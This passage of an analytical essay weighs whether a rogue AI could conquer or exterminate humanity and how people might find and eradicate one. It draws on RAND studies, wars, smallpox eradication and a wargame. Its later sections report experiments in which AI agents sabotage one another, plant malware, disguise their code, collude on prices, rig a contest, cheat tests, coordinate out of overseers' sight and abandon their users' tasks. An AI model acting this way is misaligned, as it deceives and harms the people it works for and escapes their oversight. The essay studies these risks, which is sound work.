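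Dispersal makes that second round much harder than the first. Remote communities would cut themselves off once they heard what was happening, and the attacker would then have to reach each of them. Survivors could also adapt by moving and changing how they live, even settling near the poles if the rest of the planet became too hot. In Bomford and O'Brien's terms, the attacker would struggle to put every breeding member of the population at risk, and the last removals would take the most effort.

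The team concluded that an AI would need all four of these to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that, to do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. The study also warns that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

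### Conquest takes far fewer deaths

RAND set a very high standard for the AI's success, which even the collapse of society would not meet. A campaign to subdue humanity would have succeeded long before 99.99% of people were dead. The 800,000 survivors would reassure someone worried about extinction, but they could not organise resistance.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes this criticism, pointing out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. By its count, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country of nine million surrendered. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could then take its time causing human extinction, if it wanted to.

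The ratio leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the five days of fighting. Including them, the toll was probably nearer one in 2,000, which is still tiny. The occupation that followed supports the argument more strongly than the surrender does. Dutch officials registered the country's 140,000 Jews on German orders in 1941, and the Germans later murdered about 102,000 of them. Once the occupiers controlled the police, the railways and the population records, they could kill on a scale that would have been much harder to reach during the invasion.

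But a government's surrender doesn't always end resistance. Yugoslavia surrendered to the same attacker in April 1941 after eleven days. The Germans answered resistance in Serbia by shooting up to a hundred hostages for each soldier they lost. This persuaded some resistance leaders to hold back, yet the Communist-led Partisans grew from tens of thousands of fighters in 1941 to several hundred thousand by the end of the war. The number of deaths before surrender was a poor guide to how hard Yugoslavia would be to hold.

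Both countries also had powerful allies. The Netherlands regained its freedom because Allied armies arrived, and the Partisans received weapons from Britain and help from the Soviet army. If an AI subdued every country, no outside country would be left to send an army.

Other populations were not rescued in this way. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori met to discuss their strategy and decided to keep their ancestral law against killing, but this did not work against these invaders, who killed around 300 of them and enslaved the others. By 1862, after years of slavery and disease, only 101 Moriori were still alive, although they have descendants today.

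These cases show that the ability to learn and plan does not guarantee survival, let alone freedom. But they are no basis for estimating how likely an AI would be to win, because history books are more likely to record conquests than deterred invasions. The Observatory itself accepts that calculation can neither prove nor disprove its scenario.

It also objects that RAND looked at only three routes and that a superintelligence might find others. A commenter on the article replied that the critics should then describe one. Three routes don't cover every possibility, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in RAND's result, but without an example it doesn't support the opposite conclusion.

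### A more capable opponent

Every human resistance movement that survived was fighting other humans, who learned no faster than it did. American commanders took years to accept that their enemy was choosing the battles. An AI that read every battle report within seconds might have noticed this in weeks and could have changed its tactics everywhere at once.

This limits how reassuring Vietnam can be, just as sperm whales' good record against rowing boats was a poor guide to how they would fare against better-equipped whalers. But people's ability to choose when to fight doesn't depend entirely on learning faster than the attacker. An AI that knew resisters were hiding in a city of ten million would still have to find them. The objection therefore removes much of the evidence that people would win, but it isn't evidence that they would lose.

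The same uncertainty applies to the conquests. Human conquerors understood hunger, fear and ambition from their own experience, and they could promise collaborators a place in the new order. An AI has learned about people mainly from their writing, which may be enough to subdue them, but there is no historical case to judge by.

A capable AI might also avoid most of the fighting. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. The British later governed some 300 million people in India with only about a thousand senior civil servants and a much larger number of Indian officials and soldiers. In both cases the conquerors relied on people who had their own reasons to help. The Observatory suggests that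 an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people.

Persuasion is harder to judge. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with some leading AI models for a few minutes shifted participants' political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, which is a large effect for such a short conversation. But the participants were discussing questions such as public policy and had little at stake, so the experiments don't show that an AI could talk people out of defending their families. An AI might not have to do that if it kept its role secret, because people could think they were helping an employer, a political party or their own government.

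An attacker can also weaken a resistance movement by controlling supplies. In Malaya, one of the defeats on Mueller's list, the British moved about half a million people into guarded villages, mostly rural Chinese who might otherwise have fed the guerrillas. They rationed food there and searched people at the gates. They also gave many villagers title to land and promised the country independence, which removed one of the guerrillas' main causes. In the recruitment equation, the promises lowered *a*, and hunger raised *h* by driving fighters out of the jungle. Even so, the campaign lasted twelve years, and the guerrillas never had more than about 8,000 fighters. An AI that controlled food deliveries and electronic payments could ration a whole country without moving anyone, though people would still find ways to grow, steal and share food.

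## Different aims and the need for cooperation

To subdue people, an AI needs only to make organised resistance fail. If it forced every government to surrender, it would have succeeded even with billions of people still alive. Removing a rogue AI may require finding every copy that could restart it. If people removed 99.9% of its copies, the remaining 0.1% could replace them in about 30 days, given the three-day doubling time used earlier.

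### All of the copies or enough of the people

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 hidden copies, any one of which could restart it. If investigators have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance of finding all 1,000 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 37% | 1 |
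| 0.9999 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose an AI is hunting 1,000 organisers of a resistance movement that will collapse if it loses 900 of them. If the AI has a 92% chance of finding each organiser, it will find at least 900 about 99% of the time. Investigators with the same chance of finding each hidden copy of an AI would have practically no chance of finding them all, and they would fail if they missed even one. The threshold of 900 is arbitrary, and a real movement would recruit replacements, but the AI could still succeed after missing dozens of people.

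The investigators are more likely to find every copy if many copies hide in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 copies use only ten hiding methods, with 100 copies using each, and a search exposes either all the copies using a method or none of them. If investigators expose each method with probability 0.999, they find every copy 99% of the time. They still miss one copy on average, because a rare failure now leaves at least 100 copies free instead of one or two. If there is a population threshold, one or two copies might die out where 100 would recover.

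Identical models tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work on a program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions. Copies can also vary on purpose. In another Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent planned to put a new random string in its program's name at each installation, so that rivals searching for the name would miss it.

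An AI trying to subdue humans might have to defeat every country capable of mounting a rescue. A large industrial country that stayed free could help the others, as Britain did after 1940, when it became the base for the Allied landings in France. But the AI would have only about 200 countries to deal with, and none of them is hidden.

### When the work can stop

Eradication has an advantage over subduing because the work can end. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett calls the money countries save by no longer vaccinating a "dividend". International donors spent about $100 million on eradicating smallpox, and the world has since gained about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those gains are worth $45 billion, or 450 times what the donors spent. An earlier paper by Barrett put the ratio at about 90 to 1.

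An AI that had subdued humanity would have to keep it subdued. If people had a 0.1% chance each year of overthrowing the AI, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If they had a 1% chance each year, it would have about the same chance of lasting a century. The Soviet Union crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end its reforms, but it lost its hold on all three countries in 1989.

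The chance of a successful revolt might fall over time, though, because an AI could grow stronger while people lost the skills and equipment they would need to fight it. If the annual chance began at 1% and halved every decade, the chance that people would ever succeed would be only about 18%, even if the occupation never ended.

Eradicating a rogue AI would also let people drop fewer precautions than eradicating smallpox did. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox because there was no similar disease to take its place. After removing one rogue AI, people would still have to protect their networks against the next. They could disband the teams looking for that model only if they were confident that no stored copy remained.

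Barrett also argues that where eradication is feasible, holding a disease at a very low level forever is never the best policy. Such control costs nearly as much each year as eradication would, and the cost never ends. But governments might have no better choice than to suppress a dangerous AI indefinitely if it had stored copies they could not find.

### An AI that wants to be left alone

Some AIs might have no interest in ruling people and need only to keep them from interfering, which would be a smaller task than subduing everyone. From 1904 to 1979 the United States governed a strip of Panama about ten miles wide so that it could run the canal, without having to govern the rest of the country. Even this led to riots in January 1964, over flying Panama's flag in the zone. More than 20 people were killed, and the United States then agreed to negotiate a new treaty.

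An AI might similarly hold some data centres, power stations and chip factories and ignore everyone who stayed away. But people elsewhere could still threaten it by building weapons or a rival AI. To prevent that, it would have to watch laboratories and factories all over the world, which is much closer to subduing humanity. It could stop only once it was too strong for anyone to threaten.

People also don't need to find every copy of a rogue AI if it is too weak to do much harm. They can tolerate some copies, as they have tolerated the abandoned Conficker worm. Suppose 10,000 copies each cause $100 of damage a year. Preventing that $1 million of annual damage forever would be worth about $33 million at Barrett's discount rate, far too little to justify searching the world's computers.

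Leaving a weak AI alone is risky because it may become stronger. Somebody could give it a better model, or cheaper processors could let it run many more copies. Governments that left it alone would need a way to notice the change.

### One country can undo the rest

When a single survivor is enough to restart the target, the success of an eradication campaign depends on the country that does least. In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett shows this with a simple model of vaccination. To stop a disease with a basic reproduction number of *R*0, a country must immunise at least this share of its people:

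*p*c = 1 − 1/*R*0

Polio's *R*0 is about 6, which makes the critical share 83%. The world eradicates the disease only if the lowest share in any country reaches that level:

min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*N) ≥ *p*c

Suppose each polio case infects six others where no one is immune, and 199 countries immunise 95% of their people while one immunises 70%. Suppose also that every dose works and that people mix evenly within each country. The average across countries is nearly 95%, but in the country at 70% each case still infects 1.8 others (0.3 × 6), so polio survives there and can return to the rest. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Resistance to an AI might be closer to the opposite kind of problem, since one country that stayed free could be enough to rescue others.

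Whether the last country acts depends partly on what it gains. Barrett distinguishes two situations in which eradication would benefit the world but might not happen. In the first, each country would gain by eliminating the disease only if all the others did too. Governments then need only a credible assurance that everyone will take part.

In the second, the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after all the others had done so. For example, elimination might cost it $10 million and save it $6 million, while saving the rest of the world $300 million. Success elsewhere can make the problem worse, because the last country no longer imports cases and so has less reason to vaccinate. An unenforceable agreement won't help, and the World Health Organization can't punish a country that refuses. The other countries could still solve the problem by paying the last country the $4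 million difference or a little more.

A rogue AI dangerous enough to threaten every country would reduce this conflict of interest, since even the last country would want it gone. The conflict would remain if the AI mostly stole from foreign banks. Unlike smallpox, such an AI could also offer a government something in return for being left alone, such as a share of the money or help with espionage.

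Other countries could block internet traffic from a country that sheltered the AI, much as they might close a border during an epidemic. That would protect them while the block held, but the result would be elimination within their borders rather than eradication worldwide. The block would also do little against copies that people carried out on a drive.

### How rivals paid for the end of smallpox

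Smallpox eradication shows that countries can overcome a weakest-link problem, even when the most powerful of them are enemies. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradication to the World Health Organization's members in Minneapolis in 1958, opening with a quotation from Thomas Jefferson. In *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), the historian Erez Manela notes that no Soviet delegation had attended the organisation's annual meeting since its founding ten years earlier.

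The members approved the smallpox plan but gave it very little money. The United States was more interested in eradicating malaria, its favourite project. It decided to support smallpox eradication in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation. A properly funded smallpox campaign began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later.

CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, written with cooperation between the United States and China in mind, gives three reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union managed to work together against smallpox. Eradication served each country's own interests, the World Health Organization gave them a neutral forum, and politicians mostly left the health experts alone. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979. When some doses were found to be ineffective, Donald Henderson,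 the American who led the campaign, settled the problem quietly with Soviet officials. Manela adds that rivalry itself helped, because both superpowers were competing for influence in the countries that still had smallpox.

The campaign nevertheless nearly failed for lack of money. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors gave $98 million, and the countries with smallpox spent another $200 million. The United States alone was saving about $150 million a year by the end, so it would have come out far ahead even if it had paid the donors' whole share. Yet the first budget passed by only two votes, and for seven years donors' cash contributions averaged less than $200,000 a year. Sweden and others eventually made up the shortfall.

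Barrett suggests two explanations. Each rich country hoped another would pay, and although eradication would benefit nearly everyone, no group stood to gain enough to lobby hard for it. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett concludes that in theory neither vaccination nor financing should have been vulnerable to free riding, but the campaign "very nearly failed".

The countries that held back that campaign mostly lacked ability, not motivation. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, and the extra cost of elimination was only about $17 million, but India's own attempt had failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill. Many countries would have the same problem with a rogue AI, because they have few people who could find it on their networks. Richer countries could send experts and software, as they sent epidemiologists and vaccine. But governments might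 be more reluctant to let foreign experts search their computers than to let them vaccinate their citizens.

The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox, but Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its biological weapons programme, later wrote that in the 1970s the country was stockpiling some twenty tons of the virus as a weapon. A government might likewise help remove a rogue AI from the world's networks while keeping a copy of its weights to study or use.

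### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Nine years passed between Zhdanov's proposal and a serious campaign against smallpox, but the players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise had one imaginary week. RAND ran the same scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, each time with a different group playing the US President's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

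Each session lasted two hours. In the first half, participants had to recommend a response to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, before anyone knew who was responsible. They learned that AI agents were behind it in the second half, set a week later, when the agents were already taking over factories.

What the participants wanted to do depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | China's part in it |
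|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

They thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

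Once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, participants in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted the United States to set up a private channel with China in advance, because there would be no time to build trust during the crisis. One group said the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet links, so the channel would need its own secure equipment. Participants also wanted ways to deter China and other countries from exploiting the crisis, which might make cooperation harder.

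The exercise is better evidence about the problems American officials expect than about how a crisis would end. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had its own suspicions. In the second half, the organisers also told the participants who the attacker was. In a real crisis the evidence might stay ambiguous. A capable AI would have good reason to make its attacks look Chinese to Americans and American to the Chinese, so that the two countries would not form a coalition against it.

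### Whether copies of an AI would cooperate

An AI campaign might seem to avoid these difficulties, because copies of one model have no national interests and no history of war. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes several cases that show they can coordinate without anyone asking them to. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same. During a British government test, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs.

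An AI campaign could also tolerate failures that would ruin an eradication campaign, because if one copy failed, another could take over. But a single informer could expose a secret plan. If 1,000 copies know of a plan and each has an independent 0.1% chance of telling people, the plan has only a 37% chance of staying secret. Identical copies would probably not decide independently, though. In late August Anderson knew of no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents on the improvised message board had tried to report or stop the others. This may be partly because agents seem to have found the board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

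These agents had little reason to conflict because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test. To study conflicting goals, Anthropic researchers put three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. Each copy started without information about the others. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each of several models.

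The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival software, and installed self-replicating malware. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. The same kind of deception would make it hard for governments to identify an attacker.

Copies with identical weights may therefore not cooperate, because they can receive different instructions. Copies of a rogue AI would have less reason to fight if training had given them all the same goal for the world, such as putting one particular system in charge. If each copy wanted to preserve itself or get more processors for its own task, the copies might fight much as these agents did.

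But people should not rely on such conflicts lasting. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy locking out the others or without a settlement, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those, one copy won by force and then restored the others' access. The trend is only suggestive, since Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more cooperative, and a dispute over programming languages is easier to settle than one over survival.

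Even copies that want to cooperate can get in one another's way. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when each agent knew facts the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. An AI campaign run by thousands of such agents might waste much of its effort, at least until one of them took charge.

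All these agents were Claude models, so the tests can't show how AIs from different developers would treat one another. People might be able to play such AIs off against each other, for instance by offering one of them electricity and processors in exchange for help against another. But rivals can also collude at other people's expense. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, those that could talk privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, agents still matched one another's public prices to the penny.

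Some of the truces between Mythos 5 agents had a similar drawback. The agents held a contest to see whose version of the program ran best, and one of them looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour the programming language it was using. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.
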